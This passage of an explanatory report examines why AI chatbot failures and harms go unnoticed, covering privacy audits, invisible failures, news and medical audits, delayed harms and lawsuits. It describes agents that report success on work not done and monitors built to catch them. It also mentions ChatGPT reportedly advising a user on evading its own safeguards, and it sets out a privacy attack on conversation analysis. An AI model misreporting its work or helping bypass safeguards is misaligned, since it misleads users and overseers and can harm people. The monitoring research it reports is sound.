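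The attack succeeds much less often in larger samples. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the strict attack worked on 26% of targets in a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8% in 10,000 and 2% in 100,000. The pilot's samples were larger than any of these. Anthropic judged planted conversations possible but highly impractical, because an attacker would not know the questions or dates in advance and most of the planted conversations would never enter the sample.

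Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand, and that malicious users already send Claude very large numbers of conversations. They argue that a privacy audit should assume an attacker stronger than the most likely one. This is standard practice in security, where attacks tend to become easier over time. But planting more conversations doesn't make the victim's own conversation more likely to be sampled. If Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000, an attack that works on 2% of sampled targets succeeds about once in 50,000 attempts against people with a single relevant conversation.

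The audit is good evidence that the published data are safe from people who only read them. It does not show whether Clio would protect everyone from a determined attacker with inside knowledge, and CLIOPATRA suggests it would not.

Differential privacy did better in the same experiments. Against Urania, on Claude models, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct with ε = 25, and 65% with ε = 50. But both settings give extremely weak privacy guarantees. Even with ε = 25, the definition allows one conversation to make a result 72 billion times as likely.

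### The case for leaving conversations unread

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analyzes ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves and had a model guess facts about 1,057 of the users from the rest. It identified their countries well, scoring 0.86 out of 1, and their genders fairly well, scoring 0.76, but it mistook half of the women for men. Removing names therefore leaves many people exposed and others open to false conclusions.

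A leaked conversation could reveal a bankruptcy, an illness or a plan to leave a violent partner. Businesses have trade secrets, and many also hold information about patients or clients who never agreed to share it with an AI company. Promises of deletion matter to such people. In 2025, a court in OpenAI's dispute with the New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted. VentureBeat quoted an alarmed post about the order that had drawn more than a million views, and reported that Altman had called for "AI privilege", a legal protection for conversations with AI.

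Privacy can also help failures become known. People who expect strangers to read their conversations may leave out a suicidal thought or a symptom, so the provider can't see whether the model would have responded safely. Others may switch to a model on their own computer, where nobody will learn of its mistakes. The provider's measured failure rate could then fall because its sample no longer includes the most sensitive conversations. VentureBeat reported that some users were alarmed, but not how many changed what they wrote.

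Asking people for their conversations avoids part of this conflict. Zaman and Garimella's volunteers knew the purpose of the research, agreed to take part and were paid. The researchers obtained long personal histories without the provider's permission, and neither Clio nor Urania offers outsiders that access. They discarded the model's responses because they were studying privacy, but others could ask volunteers for permission to check them. Such a study would still miss chats that volunteers had already deleted and people who would never share their histories.

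## Errors that users do not notice

Even when a provider can read a conversation, the text may contain no sign of a failure. The user may have accepted a wrong answer, said thank you and left.

### What makes an error noticeable

Users are most likely to notice an error if they know the subject, can check the answer cheaply or soon see what happens when they act on it. Three invented examples show how much this varies:

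| Error | Does the user know better? | Cost of checking | When the result appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that will not run | Often | Seconds | At once |
| A plausible but wrong dose of a medicine | Rarely | A few minutes with the leaflet | Hours or weeks later, if at all |
| A summary that leaves out a key fact | No, if they haven't read the document | As long as reading the document | When the missing fact matters |

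Users who can't read code can still tell when a program won't run, because they see an error message. They are less likely to notice when a program runs but adds up a column incorrectly, because the result looks normal.

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take a tablet four times a day when the leaflet says twice. The patient could find the mistake in minutes but has no particular reason to check the leaflet. If they then feel sick, they may blame the illness.

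Omissions are even harder to notice, because every sentence in an incomplete summary may be true. A tenant who checks each sentence of such a summary against a 40-page lease will find no mistake, even if the summary leaves out a clause that lets the landlord double the rent.

Many people skip even easy checks. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

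Checking also becomes less worthwhile as models improve. Suppose each check takes five minutes. If one answer in ten is wrong, a user who checks everything finds an average of one error every 50 minutes. If one in 100 is wrong, finding an error takes more than eight hours, and most people will reasonably stop checking. Users may therefore notice a smaller share of the errors a better model makes.

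### Failures without a complaint in WildChat

Potts and Sudhof tried to count the failures that users let pass. They started with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, removed immediate refusals and conversations that were adversarial, sexually explicit or impossible to classify, and randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest.

Models labelled the conversations in two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tagged each turn using a list of 63 signals. Fifty concerned the AI, such as a factual error, and 13 concerned the user, such as repeating a request.
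2. Opus 4.6 received a short report of these tags, but not the conversation. From the report it decided whether the conversation contained a failure, whether the user had reacted to it, and what type of failure it was.

Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations:

| Label | Meaning | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | The user gave no overt sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
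| Visible | The user objected, corrected the model or asked again | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | The user reacted to one failure but not to another | 5,557 | 9% |

The researchers sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation could contain several:

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves without getting what they needed and without saying so |
| Silent mismatch | The model gives a plausible answer to a different request from the one the user meant |
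| Confidence trap | The model states something false with certainty and the user accepts it |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the model keeps giving much the same response |
| Contradiction unravel | The model reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it |
| Partial recovery | The user or the model corrects an error, but part of the request remains unmet |
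| Mystery failure | The user did not get what they wanted, for no reason the graders could identify |

Walkaways were the most common type, followed by silent mismatches and confidence traps. Each of these three appeared in more conversations than all the visible failures combined. Only ten conversations contained a mystery failure.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can run the code. Confidence traps were associated with factual subjects, and silent mismatches with creative writing. Potts and Sudhof suggest worrying more about subjects in which users rarely complain. They caution that their measure of association can exaggerate small differences, and the differences between subjects were smaller when they compared plain percentages.

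### How far to trust the 79%

A user can notice a failure that is still counted as invisible. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. Someone who sees a bad answer and closes the page leaves no reaction in the log, so nearly every failure in these one-message conversations counts as invisible by definition. In longer conversations, where users had a chance to object, 50% of failures were invisible.

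A provider that searches its logs for complaints will generally miss a failure the user didn't complain about, whether or not the user noticed it. The often-quoted estimate that such a search would catch only 12% of failures is too low, because it leaves out the mixed conversations, in which users also objected to something. Including these conversations raises the estimate to 21%.

Walkaways are the most doubtful type, since satisfied users also leave without a word. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read the conversations themselves, they agreed on whether one was a walkaway only 49% of the time, a score of 0.16 out of 1 after correcting for chance. When both worked from the report of tags, the score rose to 0.81, but two graders who read the same short report will agree more often even if the report is wrong. The models' agreement on the tag for factual errors was only moderate, at 0.49.

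The researchers read conversations by hand to define the types, but their agreement scores measure only how well the models agree with each other. A grader that mistakes a sound conversation for a failure will usually label it invisible, because a satisfied user doesn't complain. Even so, if a third of the 62,557 flagged conversations were sound and all of those were labelled invisible, 68% of the remaining failures would still be invisible. The graders may also have missed some false statements that users accepted, which would make the true share of invisible failures higher.

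The total number of failures is less certain. If every failure in a one-message conversation was invisible, the 79% and 50% figures imply that the models failed in about 57% of those conversations. Yet the same method found failures in only 41.7% of a separate sample of 2,000 one-message conversations. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the graders may not have applied the same standard throughout.

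Potts and Sudhof gave the users' messages from that sample of 2,000 to four newer models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6), and graded the new responses in the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

The fall is encouraging, but Opus 4.6 was grading its own responses and those of models with similar abilities, so it may have missed errors that it would make itself. The finding that failures stayed invisible adds almost nothing, because users never saw the new responses and so could not have objected to them.

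Between the original responses and Sonnet's, the number tagged as off topic fell from 74 to zero, while the number tagged as making an unstated assumption about what the user wanted fell only from 316 to 199. Users can easily see that a response is off topic, but they may never learn that the model guessed what they meant. The graders often disagreed about when a model had made such an assumption, so the counts are only weak evidence that the remaining failures are harder to notice.

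### What journalists found in news answers

Experts can check answers that ordinary users would probably accept. For the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 2,709 responses that the free versions of the assistants gave to 30 standard questions in May and June 2025.

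The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Poor sourcing, such as citing an article that did not support the claim, was the most common and was a significant problem in 31% of responses. Inaccuracy was a significant problem in 20% and missing context in 14%.

Readers would notice some of these errors much more easily than others. In late May 2025, three of the assistants told some of the testers that Francis was still pope, more than a month after his death made news around the world. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it. Someone who asks about surrogacy law presumably doesn't know the answer and may have no reason to doubt a clear one.

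Invented quotations are also hard to recognise. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse workers, Perplexity attributed statements to a trade union and the city council, but the articles it cited did not contain those statements. Of the 1,053 responses that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

The assistants gave readers little warning that an answer might be wrong. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, and the journalists often found their tone too confident. Separate BBC research found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

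The study did not test the answers on readers, so it doesn't show how many errors they would have missed. The 45% is also partly due to the questions' instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave the assistants more chances to cite it wrongly. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, but all four assistants had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22% of responses.

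The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. Among the BBC's responses, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop, given samples of 362 and 237 responses. But the first test used paid versions of some assistants, so the two tests did not compare exactly the same products.

The EBU was still citing the 2025 study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

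*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a newer test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. The questions tested whether a chatbot would reject a false claim, so the results can't be compared directly with the EBU's 45%.

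In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so subtly lend credibility to conspiracy theories. A reader can look up a date, but would need to know the subject to notice that an answer leaves out the main objection to a theory.

### Medical advice and the people who receive it

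The EBU had journalists judge answers, whereas Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what people did with them in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and asked them to list the conditions they thought relevant and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right course of action, and a second group of doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

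The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they normally used at home. Given the full case description with no human involved, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants described the case to a model, the model named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. Those participants then listed a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than the people who used their normal sources.

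The first drop came partly from what people told the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed. The second drop concerns how well people recognized correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

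Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each participant saw only one answer, so neither could see that the two conflicted. Some users steered a conversation away from a mistake, but another explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

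The participants judged invented cases, and real patients might check more carefully. The conversations date from August to October 2024, and newer models probably give better advice. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether better medical knowledge will help people who don't know which symptoms to mention or which suggestion to believe.

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated medical answers from doctors and from a language model. Physicians had already sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. The participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's, and they rated even the model's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors'.

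*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial at Google, in which 802 US adults used a chatbot to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians reviewed 272 of the conversations, and users rated 460. In the conversations that both groups rated, their ratings were not significantly correlated. The researchers were testing for at least a moderate correlation, above 0.3, so a weak one may exist. The clinicians also rated medical safety highly in every group, which left few dangerous answers for users to overlook. The trial therefore suggests that patients and clinicians judge different things, but it is weaker evidence that patients miss serious errors.

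### Why invented legal citations come to light

Invented legal citations are just as plausible, but other people often check them. In 2023, a New York lawyer submitted a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had made up. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that the lawyer could not tell the false case names from real ones by reviewing them. The opposing lawyers, for the airline Avianca, looked for the cases and could not find them.

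Unlike the patient with the wrong dose, the opposing lawyers in a court case know the subject, can search a database in minutes and benefit from finding a mistake. Searching for a cited case also gives a clear result, because the case either exists or doesn't. If ChatGPT had cited a real case but misstated the ruling, the lawyers would have had to read the judgment to find out.

Sometimes users discover the error themselves. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline did not allow. He found out when he tried to claim the money, and a tribunal held the airline liable.

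Bajaj classified 53% of 36 public AI incidents as silent, meaning that they became known only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. Because all 36 eventually became known, the figure doesn't measure how many failures are never discovered.

### Agents that report success on work not done

People usually give an agent a task so that they don't have to do it themselves, and checking the work can take almost as long as doing it. If an agent updates only 150 customer records but reports that it updated 200, the user sees the same message as if it had updated all 200.

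*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes silent failures in an agent system that Wu runs to produce regular digests and analyses. A person found about 70% of these failures by reading the output as an ordinary user would and noticing, for instance, that a digest looked shallow. The system had more than 4,000 automatic tests and 800 other checks, but they showed no problem during most of the incidents. Past failures took between 13 hours and 60 days to detect.

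The most deceptive failures began with ordinary technical errors. In one case, a service returned an error page, and the language model mistook the page for news and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis". Conventional software would probably have stopped or shown the error code. Because the model's analysis was fluent, readers had to know already that there was no crisis to notice the error.

Wu then built a program to do some of this reading. It applies five rules based on past incidents. If the text matches one, a language model judges it and must quote its evidence word for word. In tests, the program caught all six examples of known failures but none of four new kinds. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left nothing in the output for it to read, such as when a process had stopped running. The program raised no alarms in 12 days of live use. Wu does not count this as a success, because there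 were no alarms to check for accuracy. These results come from one small system, whose operator also built and judged the program.

Checking an agent's claims against its own records can work much better. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested two such checks, mostly on small models. One recalculates the total in the agent's report from the data its tools returned, and the other confirms that the agent made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 sound runs, though by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. A statistical monitor that looked for unusual behaviour caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 17% of sound runs.

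The monitor did worse partly because an agent can invent a number without behaving unusually. In a separate set of naturally occurring failures, behaviour monitors caught only one of three fabrications. A simple check for a final answer caught all seven runs in which the agent had stopped early without reporting it.

Errors detected early can also be repaired before the user receives the result. When Dubey returned flagged runs to an earlier step and let the agent try again, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 52% to 73%.

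These checks work only if the software has a list of the steps the task requires and can recalculate the answer. When an agent reviews a contract, there is no total to recalculate. The log can show that the agent opened the file, but not whether it missed a clause.

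## Harms that appear long after the conversation

A contract summary that leaves out a clause does no damage until someone relies on the contract, and bad diet advice can take months to make a person ill. By then the conversation is over, and the provider may have replaced the model.

Harms that appear long after a conversation are hard to discover, partly because nobody can report them until they happen. Even then, the doctor or relative who sees the harm may not know that the person had asked a model for advice. Someone who does know may be unable to tell whether the model caused the harm or it would have happened anyway.

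### Poisoning by a salt substitute

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He said at first that he took no medicines or supplements. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how his doctors found the cause. A blood test showed far too much chloride, which was inconsistent with his normal sodium. With help from poison control specialists, the doctors concluded that bromide, a related substance, was distorting the chloride reading. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

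A man with bromide poisoning had paranoia and hallucinations, both possible symptoms of the condition. Once treatment had helped, he could explain that, after consulting ChatGPT, he had used sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months.

The doctors never saw the conversation, so the link to ChatGPT came from the patient's memory. They could only infer from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He had read that bromide can replace chloride, though probably for purposes such as cleaning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. This makes his account plausible, but it can't show whether the model gave him dangerous advice or he applied a correct statement about chemistry to his diet.

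It also helped that bromide poisoning is now so rare that the doctors had to ask where the bromide came from. If the man had followed bad advice that raised his blood pressure, they would probably have treated it without asking about chatbots. The link to a chatbot is even easier to miss when the harm resembles an illness the person already had. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by parents who allege that ChatGPT gave their daughter a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine. Without a record of the conversation, a death from epilepsy looks like the natural course of the disease.

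### What Adam Raine's parents found on his phone

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations about suicide with ChatGPT. They had expected to find the explanation in text messages or social apps, according to Engadget's *The first known AI wrongful death lawsuit accuses OpenAI*. CafeMom's *Parent Sue OpenAI After Teen Son Dies by Suicide* (2025) quotes their lawyer, Jay Edelson, as saying the family learned of ChatGPT's role only by chance. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, 137 days after his death.

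OpenAI's software had recorded signs of danger while Raine was alive. According to Tech Policy Press's summary of the parents' complaint, the company's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. A reviewer who looked only at single messages above 90% confidence would have seen 6% of the flagged messages, scattered among those of other users. Grouping the flags by account would have made the pattern much clearer.

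Fortune (2025) reports the allegation that ChatGPT sometimes offered Raine crisis resources but often did not. OpenAI denies that the chatbot caused his death. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes a court filing in which the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. Both sides rely on the same chat history, which can show which responses were bad but, even when complete, leaves room to dispute what they led to.

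### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI staff had reviewed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025, as a company vice-president confirmed in a letter to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account, and staff banned it for breaking the company's rules. They did not tell the police, because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning". She then used a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return missed it, and the company discovered it only after her name became public.

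The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the ban, according to Mother Jones (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) had also reported it by 21 February, 11 days after the shooting.

In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reports that the victims allege OpenAI's investigators considered the threat credible and recommended calling the police, but the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that public relations played any part and says that the executive accused of leading the decision was not involved.

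OpenAI had the conversations and had read at least some of them, so the difficulty in June 2025 was predicting what the user would do. O'Leary wrote that the company has since relaxed its criteria and would now refer the same account to the police. To judge the original decision not to refer it fairly, one would need to know how many similar accounts staff reviewed that belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

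The system that detected the account was looking for users who broke the rules, not for bad responses from ChatGPT. Much of what the public knows about ChatGPT's side of the conversations comes from two Mother Jones articles published in autumn 2026, more than seven months after the shooting. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the articles say that the chatbot advised the user on how to get around its own safeguards and praised an ammunition device she had made.

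### Security flaws in code that works

Programs written by a model can contain flaws that do no harm until an attacker finds them. An app may work perfectly for its owner even though anyone can read the customer records in its database. In spring 2025, Matt Palmer, an engineer at Replit, worked with a colleague to scan 1,645 apps built with a competing AI tool, Lovable, and found that 170 of them, about 10%, exposed data in this way.

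The failures in these apps were much easier to trace than a medical harm. The apps were still online, Palmer knew which tool had produced them, and he could test each one without waiting for a victim to complain. He also knew the total number of apps, so he could calculate a rate.

Code inside a company is harder to trace to a model. Programmers keep a history of every change, which shows when a faulty line appeared and who added it. But the history may not record whether that person wrote the line or accepted it from a model. If an engineer edited the model's code and a colleague approved it, the model, the engineer and the colleague all contributed to the flaw.

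### How little is known when a model is withdrawn

A model can be retired before most of its slow harms are discovered. In a hypothetical example, people use a model at a steady rate for three months, and its harms take a median of six months to surface. The delays are exponential, so a hidden harm is equally likely to surface in the next month no matter how long it has been hidden.

With a median of six months, the rate is λ = ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116 a month. A harm from a conversation t months ago has surfaced by now with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Averaging this over T months of even use gives the share of harms known on the day the provider withdraws the model:

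share known = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

For T = 3, λT is 0.347 and about 15% of the harms are known at withdrawal. The share rises to 58% six months after withdrawal and 79% after a year. If use grew steadily from zero during the three months, as it might for a new product, more of the conversations would be recent and only about 11% of the harms would be known at withdrawal.

The exponential assumption is optimistic for some harms, because it implies that many of them surface within days. Bromide poisoning, for example, appears only after bromide has built up in the body. If every harm took exactly six months to surface, none would be known when the model left service.

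These percentages also leave out harms that nobody ever traces to the model. If people eventually trace one harm in ten, only about 1.5% of all harms are known when the model is withdrawn. A provider comparing its new model with the old one on that day would have almost no record of the old model's harms.

### How epidemiologists correct for reporting delay

Health authorities have the same problem with diseases such as AIDS, because recent cases take months to appear in national statistics and the latest figures always look too low. Epidemiologists estimate how many reports are still to come from how earlier counts grew. This is often called nowcasting. Here is how it could work for harms from a chatbot, with invented numbers:

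| Conversations in | Reports by end of March | By end of June | By end of September | Estimate after three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 10 | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| April to June | | 12 | 26 | 35 |
| July to September | | | 15 | 45 |

The first two groups' combined count grew from 22 (10 + 12) in the quarter when the conversations took place to 48 (22 + 26) a quarter later, a factor of 2.18. Only the oldest group has data for the following quarter, when its count grew from 22 to 30, a factor of 1.36. Multiplying the latest group's 15 reports by both factors gives about 45.

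The problem is probably getting worse, because the corrected figures are 30, 35 and 45. Counting only the reports received by the end of September gives 30, 26 and 15, which looks like a steady improvement.

Averaging the delays of all known cases gives an estimate that is far too low, because cases with long delays are not yet among them. In the example of the model used for three months, the harms known at withdrawal have a median delay of about 25 days, although the true median is six months. Comparing each group only with its own earlier counts avoids this error.

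The correction assumes that the pattern of delays stays the same. After a widely reported lawsuit, many families might look through a relative's phone in the same week. Old cases would then arrive all at once, and the method could wrongly show a rise in harm. It also needs the date of each conversation, which the bromide report could not include. The method accounts only for harms that are reported late, so it misses those that nobody ever reports.

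### Harm that would have happened anyway

About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 72,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no influence. Many of those who died would have talked to it about their distress, since OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. A troubling conversation before a death is therefore not enough to show that the model contributed.

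The same numbers could hide a real effect. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 720 more deaths a year, which national statistics would not reveal. It could also prevent deaths, but a person who decides to live because of a conversation rarely appears in any record.

Doctors are uncertain about the role of chatbots in psychosis for similar reasons. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who first became psychotic during a period of chatbot use. They say it is unclear how often such cases are new illnesses and how often chatbots make an existing illness worse. Early psychosis may also lead someone to talk to a chatbot more, so heavy use could be a symptom as well as a cause.

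Epidemiologists express the uncertainty about a single case with a formula. If exposure multiplies a risk by R, and R is greater than 1, then the share of cases among exposed people that would not have happened without it is roughly

(R − 1) / R.

If a chatbot made some harm 1.5 times as likely, it would be responsible for a third of the cases among its users, but for any one harmed user, the harm would more likely than not have happened anyway. US civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so every harmed user could lose in court if statistics were the only evidence. A chat log can change the outcome, for instance if it shows the model talking a user out of calling for help.

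### Reports, trials and donated conversations

Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports from doctors or patients who suspect that a medicine has caused harm. Most cases go unreported, even obvious ones. The Canadian programme received reports of only 4% of cases of one life-threatening skin reaction.

Drug regulators can still find warning signs without knowing how many people take a drug or how many have a side effect. They compare the share of one drug's reports that mention the side effect with the share for all other drugs. The same could be done for chatbots. If 20 of 200 reports about one chatbot mentioned a delusion, and 40 of 2,000 reports about the others did, the ratio would be 10% / 2% = 5. The ratio would be the same if people reported only one in fifty problems of every kind, because underreporting would affect both shares equally. But if news coverage doubled the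 reports of delusions for the first chatbot alone, the ratio would rise to about 9 without any change in the chatbot.

Spontaneous reports work best for rare and distinctive harms such as bromide poisoning, because doctors have no reason to suspect a drug when the illness is common. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was on the market for about five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004. The decisive evidence came from a randomised trial of about 2,600 people, in which those taking the drug had roughly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those taking a placebo. Many people of the participants' age have heart attacks anyway, so no single case would have looked strange.

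#### Four weeks of daily conversations

A randomised trial can separate cause from coincidence because it assigns people to treatments by chance. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

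After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely at the end than those who used text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Talking about personal topics left people slightly lonelier than choosing their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

The most worrying result was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study was not randomised. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to the chatbot more.

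The trial can compare voice with text, but it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant used a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain this.

The study was also short for detecting slow harm. If harms took a median of six months to appear, only about 5% of those from the four weeks of conversations would have appeared by the end. The average participant talked to the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for less than 28, so the study provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with one.

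A longer trial with a comparison group would help researchers study loneliness, which they can measure in everyone, but it would be impractical for rare disasters. Reliably detecting a doubling from one case in 10,000 people to two would take about 240,000 people in each group, by the rule of thumb for comparing two samples. Researchers also could not ethically assign people to conversations they expected to be dangerous.

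#### Histories from people who were harmed

Affected users and their families can share complete chat histories, which are the best evidence of what a model wrote. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek idea of the good life) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions with ChatGPT, and he believes the conversations convinced his son that a character like his was bound to suffer. An outside reader might see each exchange as ordinary philosophy, and a grader looking for crude encouragement of self-harm could miss every one of these exchanges.

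The count shows what the two discussed, not what effect the conversations had. Thousands of other teenagers may have had similar conversations and been fine, but their parents had no reason to look. Histories from affected users alone therefore can't show whether such conversations cause harm.

Researchers could investigate these delayed harms with a case-control study, which compares people who suffered a harm with similar people who did not. If the model had endorsed a delusion in the chat histories of 60 out of 100 affected people and 20 out of 100 others, the odds ratio would be (60/40) / (20/80) = 6. That would be a strong association, although people who were already ill might have prompted such replies. Ordinary users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan have shared their histories for pay, so recruiting a comparison group seems feasible. But the histories of people who have died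 may be unavailable if relatives cannot open their accounts.

### How courts obtain the logs

A plaintiff in a US civil court can use discovery to demand relevant documents from the other side. These can include records that users can't see, such as internal flags and emails about a decision to ban an account. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Edelson said the Raines would use discovery to ask how many other cases of self-harm were connected with OpenAI's products.

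Governments sometimes need the same procedure. When British Columbia's attorney general announced the province's own lawsuit in California, she said OpenAI had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province can also investigate through an inquest ordered by its chief coroner, which will examine the role of AI (JURIST, 2026, *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*).

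Evidence submitted to a court does not automatically become public. OpenAI asked the judge to keep the shooter's logs sealed. On 3 December 2026 she ruled that the company had not given specific, compelling reasons, and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. According to the Canadian Press, OpenAI had cited the province's privacy law, although the province opposed the sealing.

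OpenAI also relied on the US Stored Communications Act, which prohibits certain services from disclosing their users' messages. The judge found that the company had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling does not bind other courts, and if they decide that the law does apply, families could find it much harder to get logs directly from a provider.

A court can also dismiss a case before much evidence becomes public. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' claims. In another case, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

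Lawsuits reveal individual cases in more detail than any other channel, but their number is a poor measure of how common a harm is. By Bond's count, people had filed more than 30 suits against AI companies over deaths and other harms to chatbot users before 2 September 2026, when 30 people present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco. Each suit required someone to suspect the model first and then find a lawyer, so legal discovery can't help a family that never learns there was a conversation.

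### What providers must report

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some companies to report serious failures to the authorities:

| Rule | Status | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025 | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | Without undue delay |
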